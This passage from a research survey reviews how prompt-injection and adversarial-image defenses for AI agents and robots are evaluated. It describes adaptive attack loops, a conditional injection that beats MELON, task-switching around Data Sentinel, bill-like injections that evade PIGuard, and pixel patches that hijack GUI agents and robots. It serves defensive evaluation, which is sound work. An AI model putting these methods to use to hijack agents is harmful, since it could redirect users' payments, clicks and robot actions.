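Part of the problem with detectors was how their performance was measured. Designers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a contaminated text a higher suspicion score than a clean one. A detector in use also needs a cutoff score for flagging texts, and AUC does not show whether that cutoff is well chosen. Attention Tracker, which monitors a model's attention patterns, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on the exam questions but missed 69% of the attacks. PromptGuard, a filter from Meta, had an AUC of 0.92 on the language tasks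 but flagged 89% of clean texts.

On the language tasks, Attention Tracker caught every handwritten attack but missed 66% of attacks optimized to keep its suspicion score low. It missed 96% when the optimizer could also reword the injected instruction.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues published the largest of these re-evaluations in October 2025, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested 12 defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. They described attacks in general as a four-step loop instead of inventing a new trick for each defense. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by running them against the defended system, selects the promising ones, and uses those to update how it proposes the next batch. The image attack PGD also fits this description. Nasr's group ran the loop in four forms.

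The gradient form was GCG. The researchers used it against only one defense, because gradient search over text is still unreliable.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model without safety training wrote the attacks. It received the method section of the paper that introduced the defense, then made five attempts, receiving the defended system's output and a score after each one. The researchers ran 32 of these five-attempt sessions for each test case. A training algorithm then compared the sessions and adjusted the attacker's weights to make higher-scoring behavior more likely.

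The search form improves a pool of candidate texts without updating the attacker's weights. At each step, a program gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a selection of earlier attempts and their results, and the model writes eight new versions. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10. The grades are necessary because, until an attack succeeds, a plain record of success or failure can't guide the search. To keep the pool varied, the program stores the best candidate for each combination of length and diversity. Each search could query the defended system up to 800 times.

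In the fourth form, people carry out the loop themselves. Nasr's group held a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed a text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed the text, and then revised the text. Shorter attacks earned more points, which gave contestants a reason to keep experimenting after a first success. They did not know whether a defense was running, so they could adapt only to the agent behavior they saw.

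An automated attacker may also learn to exploit the way its attacks are scored. In a version of the StruQ test that let the attacker choose the target phrase, it found that repeating a phrase many times made the model likely to echo it. These attacks scored high but gave no evidence about how well the defense worked. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend reading the attacks as well as the scores.

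### Defenses that change the prompt or the model

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Prompt Sandwiching is another name for repeating the user's request. The table gives Nasr and colleagues' results for the defenses they tested on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, along with the search attack's results for GPT-5 Mini.

| Defense | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
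|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly affected even the static attack. The 1% static attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues report for such defenses comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist such attacks. The search attack still reached 99% against that combination. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defense, so even a defense that did nothing would get a perfect score on the static test.

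MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to resist injections. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search reached 96%. StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a training method aimed at jailbreaks, failed in every case against the reinforcement-learning attacker. The successful attacks on these trained models were mostly written to look like messages from the system.

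Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images never protected as well as adversarial training does. These language models were also trained on attacks prepared in advance.

### Filters and hidden checks

Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate models that screen text for attacks. When they screened text for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search had an attack success rate of 71% against PIGuard and at least 90% against the other three. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes about a new procedure or a missing record. A filter strict enough to block them would also block similar genuine notes.

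PIGuard did better, but the agent completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it. Protect AI Detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their remaining protection if tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

The last two defenses rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the key doesn't appear. The reinforcement-learning attacker got around this by changing the task from judging a text's sentiment to detecting spam, and presenting the change as a clarification. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model, and the check still passed.

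The attacker's early attempts against Data Sentinel were crude and all scored badly. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked, and it then improved quickly. A tester with a smaller budget could have stopped before then and concluded that the defense held.

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call was probably triggered by the tool results, so MELON blocks it. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search run without a description of this design reached an attack success rate of 76%, because some texts happened to trigger the harmful call only in the normal run. When given a description, the search quickly found a conditional attack that asks for the harmful action but tells any system making a summary to ignore that request, which raised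 the success rate to 95%.

Adaptive attackers usually have both feedback from the defended system and knowledge of its design. Against MELON, feedback alone was enough for a 76% attack success rate, and knowledge of the design added 19 points. The attacker needed to know only that MELON's hidden request asked for a summary, not its exact wording. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the designers should have assumed that attackers would know that much.

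### People, search and the limits of the scores

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search on 29 combinations of scenario, defense and model that both had attempted. At least one contestant succeeded in each combination, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

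The contest also shows why averaging over attacks is misleading. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, 11.1% of submitted texts succeeded without MELON and only 0.4% with it, but contestants still found 69 texts that beat MELON. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks text can hardly make an agent easier to hijack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had learned.

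The researchers list several limits. They gave their attackers large budgets. They also used different benchmarks, models and attack methods for different defenses, so the scores cannot be used to rank the defenses. The table above shows that the order also changes with the model. PIGuard was clearly the hardest to beat on Gemini 2.5 Pro but did no better than Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, where Protect AI Detector had a higher ASR than no defense. The researchers also left out defenses that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks could not work against them.

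The two percentages also measure different things. The static ASR comes from sending one prepared message, while the search ASR is the share of scenarios in which at least one candidate worked within 800 queries, with each search run against a particular user task. An attacker who cannot rehearse against the same agent doing the same task would do worse, so part of the jump from 30% to 100% on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from the extra tries and the known task.

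But most of the successful searches needed far fewer than 800 queries. The median number before the first success was between 14 and 46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 with GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defense. Critics who find such attackers unrealistic therefore have a stronger case against the rehearsal than against the number of queries.

### Why stored attacks missed these failures

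Stored attacks missed so many failures partly because defenders had seen the same texts. Many defenses learn from known attacks, so testing them with similar attacks mainly measures how well they learned. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Many of the successful attacks also included a part aimed at the defense. The conditional instruction that beat MELON and the string that controlled Zhan's paraphraser would be pointless against an undefended agent, so nobody collecting attacks on undefended models would have had a reason to write them. When Zhan's group tried each of its strings on all the defenses, most worked best against the defense they were designed to beat.

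Attacks also transfer unevenly between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyzes a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A stored collection of attacks consists largely of texts that beat older and weaker models, so testers who use it on a new model are relying on the kind of transfer that rarely works.

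By the same evidence, fresh attacks on the strongest available model should make a much better stored test set, at least until developers train against them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents red-teaming competitions as a way to keep tests current now that models resist known static attacks. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

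### Coding assistants that read the defense

*Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a paper from the December 2025 NeurIPS workshop *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*, suggests that ordinary coding assistants can do some of the skilled work of writing a new attack for each defense. The researchers gave assistants such as Claude Code the source code of Data Sentinel, MELON and the rule-based agent defense DRIFT. The assistants worked out how each defense operated, found its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote plain-language attacks to exploit them. These attacks raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

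The agents that Carlini and colleagues tested on image defenses in *AutoAdvExBench* had struggled more, probably in large part because those attacks involved programming. To break a prompt-injection defense, an agent may only need to read the code and write a persuasive paragraph.

The agents in *Claudini* developed their attack algorithms on unrelated models by trying to force them to produce random text. The algorithms still worked against MetaSecAlign. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defense.

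*Climbing the Hill* (2026) extended the reinforcement-learning approach by training an attacker model on a series of increasingly hard targets. The trained attacker succeeded against frontier models it had never trained on. It writes new text for each case, so it doesn't depend on the same string working on different models, as stored attacks do. It also got past SecOPD, a defense designed specifically to resist adaptive attacks.

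## 2025 and 2026: attacks on GUI agents and robots when the scene changes

An attacker who plants text on a web page can expect an agent to read the same words wherever they appear. A planted image is less reliable because a GUI agent receives it as part of a screenshot, and on a live site the image's position and the content around it keep changing. Even late-loading content can shift the whole layout.

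### Two older attacks on changing pages

Zhang and colleagues built a test around this problem. The attacker is a seller who has doctored a product photo. The seller has the weights of the agent's model but cannot predict where the image will appear, what will surround it, or what the agent will have done before reaching the page.

The researchers simulated six sites: the shops Amazon and Taobao, the social platforms RedNote and Bilibili, and the streaming services NetEase Cloud Music and QQ Music. Each site had 1,200 test screenshots. Every screenshot came with a user instruction and contained the attacker's image somewhere. The attack succeeded only if the agent's model answered with an exact command to open one particular web address. Even an extra space counted as a failure.

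They compared their own attack, Chameleon, with two older ones. All three make small changes to an image's pixels. The older attack labeled PGD, after its optimizer, follows *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) and optimizes the image without a page around it. The other is the malicious image patch (MIP) from *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), which was optimized across a dozen screenshots. The table gives average ASRs over the six sites.

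| Model behind the agent | PGD | MIP | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% |

An image that hijacks one agent in nine would be a serious problem on a busy site, so Zhang and colleagues understate the older attacks' success rates when they describe them as close to zero. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million could still compromise hundreds of machines.

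The averages also combine widely varying results across sites. Chameleon's ASR ranged from 8% for UI-TARS on QQ Music to 77% for LLaVA on NetEase Cloud Music.

### Training on simulated pages

Chameleon applies the idea of expectation over transformation to web pages. A language model removes the content from a real page, leaving a template with the site's layout and styling. A program then fills the template with products or posts from a collection of more than 5,000 items per site, puts the attacker's image in one of the slots, and renders a screenshot. Another model writes an instruction that a user might give on that page. The optimizer gets a newly composed page at each of 5,000 steps, so it can't rely on one slot or one set of neighboring items.

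Zhang and colleagues noticed that failed attacks often coincided with the model's attention spreading to other items on the page. They therefore added a term that rewards attention to the attacker's image. In simplified form, the optimizer looks for the pixel change δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,p}\Big[\, L\big(M(s_\delta,\, p),\, \hat{a}\big) + \lambda\, \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{out}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{in}}} \,\Big]$$

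Here *s_δ* is a simulated page containing the altered image, *p* the user's instruction, *M* the agent's model and *â* the command the attacker wants. The error *L* is small when the model is likely to give that command. The fraction is the model's average attention outside the image divided by its average attention inside it, and λ, set to 0.3, is the weight on this fraction.

The simulated pages contributed more to the attack's success than the attention term did. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with 100 screenshots collected by hand, the average ASR fell from 32.6% to 16.7% on OS-Atlas and from 50.1% to 34.0% on LLaVA. Removing only the attention term lowered the rates to 28.0% and 42.6%.

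Variety may not explain the whole benefit of the simulated pages. The test pages came from the same simulator, so the simulated training pages also closely resembled the test. The 100 hand-collected screenshots differed from the simulated pages in both number and origin. It would have been fairer to compare an image trained on 100 simulated pages with one trained on thousands.

### Did the changing page cause the drop?

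Zhang and colleagues conclude that tests on static pages overestimated how well the older attacks work. However, they tested only changing pages and took the high static success rates from the earlier papers, which used other models and other goals. A direct comparison would have run the same images on the same models with both static and changing pages.

Aichberger and colleagues' experiments provide part of the missing comparison. They attacked an agent on a simulated Windows computer through either a desktop background or an image in a social media post. The altered image made the agent write a short malicious program, which the computer then ran. Images optimized for one screenshot and one user request worked every time on that pair. They worked 31% to 100% of the time with new requests on the same screenshot, depending on the program and how randomly the model chose its words, but never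 worked on 12 new screenshots.

A changed screen can therefore make an optimized image fail completely. But Aichberger's group also trained images on 12 screenshots and 12 requests together, and these succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on new screens with new requests. The images' positions stayed the same in this test. The desktop image was in the center of the background, and the social media post always came first in the feed.

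The moving position could explain the rest of the fall, from at least 75% to about 6–11%, but the two tests differed in other ways too. Vision-language models cut a screenshot into small squares and process each square as a unit, so moving an image by a few pixels can divide its pattern differently. Aichberger's images, however, also covered about a seventh of the screen, which is large for a product photo. Aichberger's multi-screen images needed 20,000 to 28,000 optimization steps, while Zhang's group gives 5,000 as its setting. If that limit applied to MIP as well, some of the failure may come from stopping the optimization early.

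So the older results overstate how well the attacks work on pages where content moves, but nobody has measured by how much. Zhang and colleagues could have measured this by keeping the image in one slot in their simulator.

### Conditions that stayed fixed for Chameleon

Chameleon's test pages had new products, posts and instructions, but they used the same six templates as its training pages. The results therefore apply to an attacker who has copied the site's current design, and don't show how well the attack works after a redesign.

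The attacker also had the weights of the victim's model, which mattered a great deal. OS-Atlas and UI-TARS are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL, and images transferred moderately well within this family. On one site, an image made for Qwen2-VL succeeded 14% of the time on OS-Atlas, and one made for OS-Atlas succeeded 19% of the time on Qwen2-VL. LLaVA has a different architecture and training data, and no image transferred between it and the other three models in either direction. If an attacker doesn't know which model visitors use, the expected success rate is an average over models as well as pages, and these zeros would lower it sharply.

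Every test screenshot contained the attacker's image. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* similarly started each agent on the page with the image, on the reasonable ground that a success rate means little if the agent never sees the attack. But an attacker whose listing is on page nine of the search results gets a much lower success rate than any of these papers report. Estimating harm on a live site requires multiplying the attack success rate by the chance that an agent sees the image.

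In one demonstration that went beyond single screenshots, Zhang and colleagues let a UI-TARS agent control a browser on an isolated copy of NetEase Cloud Music and asked it to open the first recommended playlist. The agent opened the playlist when the page contained the original image, but immediately opened the attacker's promotional site when the page contained the altered one. This shows that the attack can work on a running agent, but a single case on a static copy of one page gives little evidence of how often it would work.

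The same paper also tests a defense against a fixed attacker. Adding random noise to every uploaded picture cut Chameleon's ASR on RedNote from 61% to 12% for LLaVA and from 26% to 1% for OS-Atlas. Zhang and colleagues call this defense highly effective, although it visibly degrades photographs. They report no results for an attack trained with the noise in place. An attacker who knew about the noise could add it to the simulated pages and average over it, which is how researchers broke the randomized image defenses of 2018.

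Even so, Chameleon's results show that these models remain vulnerable on changing pages to an attacker who has their weights, although the older attacks failed there. The exact-match rule probably makes the measured rates somewhat too low.

### Clicking a target that has moved

Many web agents label each clickable item on a page, ask the model which one to choose, and click the item with that label. The attacker's listing may be item 3 on one page and item 7 after the next search. An image trained to make the model answer "click 3" would then send the agent to another seller's product.

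Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, built an attack called WebMirage around this problem. Like Chameleon, it trains on recomposed pages, but it also updates the desired answer each time:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{k,\,z}\Big[\, L\big(I_{k,z}(\delta),\, y_k\big) \,\Big]$$

The image occupies slot *k* among neighboring images *z*, *I* is the resulting page, and *y_k* is the answer that would make the agent click the attacker's item on that page. WebMirage also analyzes the agent's code to find which words of the model's answer determine the click. Ignoring the rest reduced by 87% the number of words or word pieces it had to control.

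The researchers counted an attack as a success only if the browser clicked the attacker's item. On 2,250 tasks, WebMirage succeeded 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the agent, while the researchers' version of Chameleon succeeded 17% to 18% of the time.

That second figure should not replace Zhang's results, because the two groups tested Chameleon differently. Zhang's group trained it to open a fixed web address, which stays the same however the page numbers its items. Han's group gave it the goal of clicking one fixed number, which is wrong whenever the numbering changes, and allowed pixel changes only half as large. The comparison does show that a fixed answer is a poor target when an attacker wants clicks on an item that moves.

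The test that produced the 85% to 96% also used page versions on which WebMirage had been optimized, although the user requests were new. The result is therefore closer to a fixed-scene result than the contrast with Chameleon suggests. Han and colleagues tested unseen pages separately.

The attack's success rate against one of the agents fell to between 69% and 80% on home-services sites, where users ask for attributes such as childcare experience that a photo doesn't show. Listings there also often have smaller pictures, and the attacker cannot choose the thumbnail size. When the researchers let that agent continue after the hijacked click, the average success rate fell only from 90.0% to 86.9%, mostly because of loading errors, pop-ups and login pages. For this attack, a one-step test therefore gave a reasonable estimate of how often the agent would complete the hijacked purchase or booking.

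### A robot patch in four corners

*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the direct comparison missing from the work on web pages. It attacks world action models, which control a robot by learning how a scene will change along with the robot's movements. The attack used a patch that covered about 6.5% of the model's camera input. The researchers optimized the patch on six frames from a single task, using only a publicly available image encoder that several of these models share.

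Placing the patch in the upper-left corner of the external camera's view cut the completion rate of a model called FastWAM from 97.65% to zero across 40 simulated tasks with 50 attempts each. The researchers then tried all four corners. The table shows how often the robot completed its task, so a low figure means a successful attack.

| Patch | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
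|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 81.45% | 97.55% | 96.20% | 93.80% |
| Optimized for that corner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimized for upper left, then moved | 0% | 93.50% | 94.85% | 95.00% |

A single patch optimized for one corner did about as little damage as random pixels when it was moved to another. If all four corners were equally likely and the attacker had to choose this patch in advance, the robot would still complete 71% of its attempts. A tester who re-optimized the patch for every corner could nevertheless truthfully report that the attack works at all four positions.

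These results come from the same model, tasks and patch size, so position clearly caused the difference. Lu and colleagues never trained a patch on varying positions, so the results do not show that every robot patch must fail when moved. The moved patch is like an ordinary adversarial example made without expectation over transformation. They also did not test small shifts, so the distance at which the attack stops working is unknown.

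A fixed position is also more realistic for some robots than for a web page. A factory camera may stay in one place for years, and an attacker who knows its view can choose where to put a sticker. But the simulation pasted the patch over the camera image throughout each attempt, which seems less realistic. A real sticker would disappear whenever the robot's arm passed in front of it, and it would move in the view of a wrist-mounted camera.

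Patch size affected the results as abruptly as position did. When the patch grew from 3.35% to 3.96% of the input, FastWAM's success rate fell from 65.6% to 3.9%, while random patches of those sizes made almost no difference. Testing at only one size could therefore make the same attack look mediocre or highly effective.

Changing the task made little difference. On a second benchmark, one patch stopped FastWAM on all 50 tasks. The patch changed the encoder's output in nearly the same direction whatever the camera showed, which probably explains why six frames of one task were enough. It also transferred to three other models that use the same encoder, reducing their success rates to 1.0%, 1.45% and 10.6%. With patches made for a different kind of robot model, FastWAM still succeeded about 76% of the time, only about five points less than with a random patch.

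Lu's group also reports tests on a physical robot arm that had to put a banana in a bowl. The success rate fell from 92% to 0% for FastWAM and from 80% to 20% for a second model. But the paper's ethics statement describes all experiments as simulations in which the researchers edited the camera images. Because these accounts conflict, the physical results need more support than the simulated ones.

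### Other ways to vary a robot's scene

Robot studies from late 2025 onward differ in which parts of the scene they let vary. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) trained patches with random positions, skews and rotations, and reports that location made no difference on a physical robot. This is based on three trials with the patch in a different place each time, and the robot failed in all three. Even if moving the patch had cut the attack's success rate to 70%, it would still succeed three times in a row about a third of the time. This was also one of the patches that barely affected FastWAM in TAPDreamer's tests, so training on varied positions didn't make it transfer to a different kind of model.

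In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), the attacker must place a patch at a random location and can access only the public vision-language model from which developers built the robot's model. In *DRIFT* (2026), the attacker has the robot model's weights but must use one unchanged patch for all tasks, scenes and attempts.

Time can also be a fixed condition. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, object that earlier attackers had access to the robot's entire sequence of movements when they made a patch. A real attacker would have to act before the sequence was complete. Their attacker sees only a short opening part of the sequence, then must choose one patch for all the remaining frames. This attacker still sees some of the particular task before making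 the patch, which someone printing a sticker in advance would not.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker can choose where to put the patch. The researchers train a patch beneath the object that the robot has to move. Placing the same patch beside a different object then disrupts the robot's handling of that object, with no new optimization. The attack requires a constant relation between the patch and an object, which is easier to arrange in a kitchen or warehouse than a constant position in the camera's view.

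### Names, icons and instructions on a screen

Attacks that use readable text or ordinary icons are affected by their position on the screen for different reasons. In *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on phone agents with the malicious content in each corner of the screen. Three targeted perception, the stage at which an agent works out what is on the screen. The other two planted instructions for the language model that decides what to do.

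| Attack | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular app's name on another app's icon | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| App name written on the wallpaper | 78% | 78% | 58% | 60% |
| Characters that confuse the agent's software | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Instruction on a product picture | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Instruction to reveal private information | 51% | 40% | 33% | 42% |

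The three perception attacks vary by 20 to 40 percentage points, which Yang's group attributes to reading order. Some agents list the text on a screen from the top left and tap the first match, so a fake "Chrome" label succeeds if it comes before the real one. To exploit this, an attacker must know where the real icon is, which depends on how the phone's owner has arranged the screen. One agent that numbered each clickable element before choosing resisted the fake icon completely.

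Planted instructions were less sensitive on average, but the difference between the two kinds of attack is less clear than the paper suggests. The attack on private information varied by 18 points, almost as much as the wallpaper attack. The shopping instruction varied by only two points, partly because it succeeded nearly every time, which left little room for variation. A sentence on a product picture works wherever the model can read it, while a pixel pattern has to reach the model in nearly the form it was optimized for.

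In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) pasted ordinary, harmless interface icons onto screenshots to make agents click in the wrong place. A language model suggested which icons to add and where, then added more if the agent still clicked correctly. The researchers tested 19 models from eight families. On the most robust models, icons chosen this way caused 3.5 to 6.9 times as many misses as random ones.

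Icons developed against two different source models had success rates within about one percentage point of each other on every other model. This suggests that the icons exploit a confusion common to many models, unlike Chameleon's pixel patterns, which failed outside one family. But the program designed each arrangement for a particular screenshot and had access to the instruction and the correct place to click. The test therefore varied the model but kept the scene and task fixed. An advertiser who had to place the same icons before knowing what a user would see or want would probably do much worse.

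### Changing the task and the model

Optimized pixels seem far more likely to keep working after a change of task than after a change of position. Aichberger's single-screen images often worked with other requests but never on other screens, and the TAPDreamer patch stopped FastWAM on 90 tasks but failed when placed in another corner. The success of written injections depends more on which model reads the text and, with stronger models, on whether the text fits the task.

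*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two ways of finding injections on AgentDojo, using 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal chosen from its four settings. The first, GCG, searches for strings of odd-looking tokens. In the second, tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), a language model writes several injections, a second model scores how the agent responds, and the program keeps the best ones to revise further.

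For each method, the researchers ran a single-task version that knew the exact task and a universal version that searched for one reusable wrapper for any attacker goal. The universal version trained on 18 pairs from three settings, none from the travel agency, and did slightly better in every comparison. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP reached 45.2% with the universal version and 44.6% with the single-task version, while GCG reached 24.1% and 23.0%. On GPT-5, TAP reached 4.7% and 4.5%.

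An attacker who knows the task could always use the universal injection, so the best single-task attack cannot be weaker than the best universal one. These results indicate that the single-task searches did not find the best attack. A universal TAP search took about 2.4 hours, compared with 0.6 for a single-task search. Testing on several tasks may also have steered the universal search away from tricks that worked only by chance. These agents would not have looked much safer if the tests had assumed that the attacker didn't know the task.

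That conclusion depends on having a capable model write the attacks. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, the single-task rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6%, but the universal rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. A tester using GPT-5-mini would have concluded that changing tasks is a strong obstacle.

In the travel setting, which was not used in the universal search, TAP's injections remained nearly as effective on Qwen3-4B but never worked on GPT-5. Different kinds of text worked on each model. Qwen3-4B often followed a generic announcement that a higher authority had overridden its task, which makes as much sense in a travel booking as in an email. GPT-5 mostly ignored such announcements. The injections that worked on it looked like ordinary content of the document it was reading, or like a step it had to take before it could do what the user wanted, and such text has to suit the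 setting. The zero success rate on GPT-5 is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only four universal searches.

Hofer and colleagues also took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using 20 task pairs.

| Target model | Made for one task | Made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
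| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The source rates are higher than GCG's overall average because the researchers selected cases where the injection had already worked. Within the Qwen family, many of the strings still worked on a model eight times larger. Training on many tasks seems to have helped strings transfer, since the universal strings kept about three quarters of their success on Qwen3-32B, while the single-task strings kept only two fifths.

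Almost no attacks transferred outside the model family to GPT-5, as with Chameleon and LLaVA. GPT-5 is still vulnerable to automated attacks that can query it directly. Universal TAP searches succeeded on only 4.7% of attempts, but at least one of four searches found a working injection for 30% of the task pairs.

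## 2026: benchmarks that write new attacks for each defense

AgentDojo's design let testers add a new attack for each defense, but they had to write each one themselves. In 2026 several groups published benchmarks that automate this step. The tester installs a defense, and a language model searches for text that gets past it.

### AutoDojo's six rounds

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, uses AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings, which together give 389 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. The attacker can plant text in something the agent will read, such as a bill or a hotel review, but does not know which defense is running or what the user will ask.

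The program handles one attacker goal and one place to hide the injection at a time. It starts with injections from existing attacks, including AgentDojo's important-message text, runs each against the defended agent, and ranks them by how many user requests they hijack. Gemini 3.1 Pro then analyzes the top five to infer why some did better than others and what kind of defense might be running. It uses this analysis to write one new injection by revising a leading text, combining two of them, or trying another style. The program tests the new text, adds it to the ranking, and repeats the process with the updated ranking. After six rounds, it returns the best of the newly written texts.

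The only feedback is the number of successes. A real attacker could often get this too. For example, someone who redirects payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive, even though they can't see the failures. In the formula for *V*, the count estimates the expectation over user tasks, and the six rounds are a short search for the maximum. CAISI held some tasks out, but this search appears to use the same user requests as the final measurement, so the results may be slightly too high for new requests.

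The table gives results for an agent running GPT-4o-mini. DataFilter is a language model fine-tuned to delete injected instructions from whatever the agent reads.

| Defense | Utility without attacks | Static ASR | AutoDojo ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
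| Protect AI Detector | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |

PIGuard went from a perfect score to letting through an average of 28.0% of attacks, while defenses that limit an agent's actions stayed below 8%. PIGuard's rate varied widely by setting, with 56.3% in banking, 15.2% in Slack and 8.6% in travel.

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. AgentDojo's stock attack message is a direct instruction to the assistant to send money. PIGuard, which checks each sentence, deleted nearly all of that message. AutoDojo generated text that looked like the rest of an ordinary bill, with the attacker's account as the payee. No sentence contained a command, so PIGuard left the text unchanged and the agent paid the attacker.

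Against weak defenses, AutoDojo's figure is lower than the static one because Ma and colleagues do not let the program return a starting text unchanged. They set this rule so that the result measures what rewriting adds. A real attacker would send the starting text wherever it worked better. The larger of the two figures is therefore the better estimate of *V*, though it is still only a lower bound.

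The search appears to stop well short of the best attack. When the researchers gave the optimizer the reason each attempt had failed and PIGuard's internal scores, the ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. As in the re-evaluations of image defenses, doing worse with more information is a sign of a weak attack. The optimizer had concentrated on passing the filter and wrote texts that no longer worked on the agent.

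On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo reached only 4.6% attack success against PIGuard. Nasr's group had reached 71% against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a much larger search. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the 4.6% result does not show that PIGuard is secure.

Ma's group also released a library of the injections AutoDojo had produced. These injections become static attacks when testers reuse them against a new defense.

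### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user's request leaves to outside content, then measured AutoDojo's ASR for each kind, again on GPT-4o-mini. Some requests specify everything, such as a request to change an address that includes the new one. A request to pay the bill in a certain file specifies the action but leaves the amount and the payee to the file. A request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address leaves even the action open.

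| Defense | Everything specified | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Protect AI Detector | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |

These filters look for text that reads like an instruction. When the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list, the agent has to follow outside instructions, so an attacker can plant one that looks like another item on the list. A filter strict enough to delete it would probably delete the genuine items too. The static attack's success rates on the undefended agent follow the same order, rising from 43.3% for fully specified requests to 87.5% for open ones, so adaptation did not create the pattern.

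The exact sizes are less certain because only 24 of the 389 cases leave the action open, and those come from four user tasks, three of them in the Slack setting. PIGuard's 54.2% is 13 of those 24 cases. The travel setting has no open tasks and the Slack setting has no fully specified ones, so some of the difference may come from the settings. AgentDyn, a benchmark with 114 open cases, showed the same order in two of the three settings.

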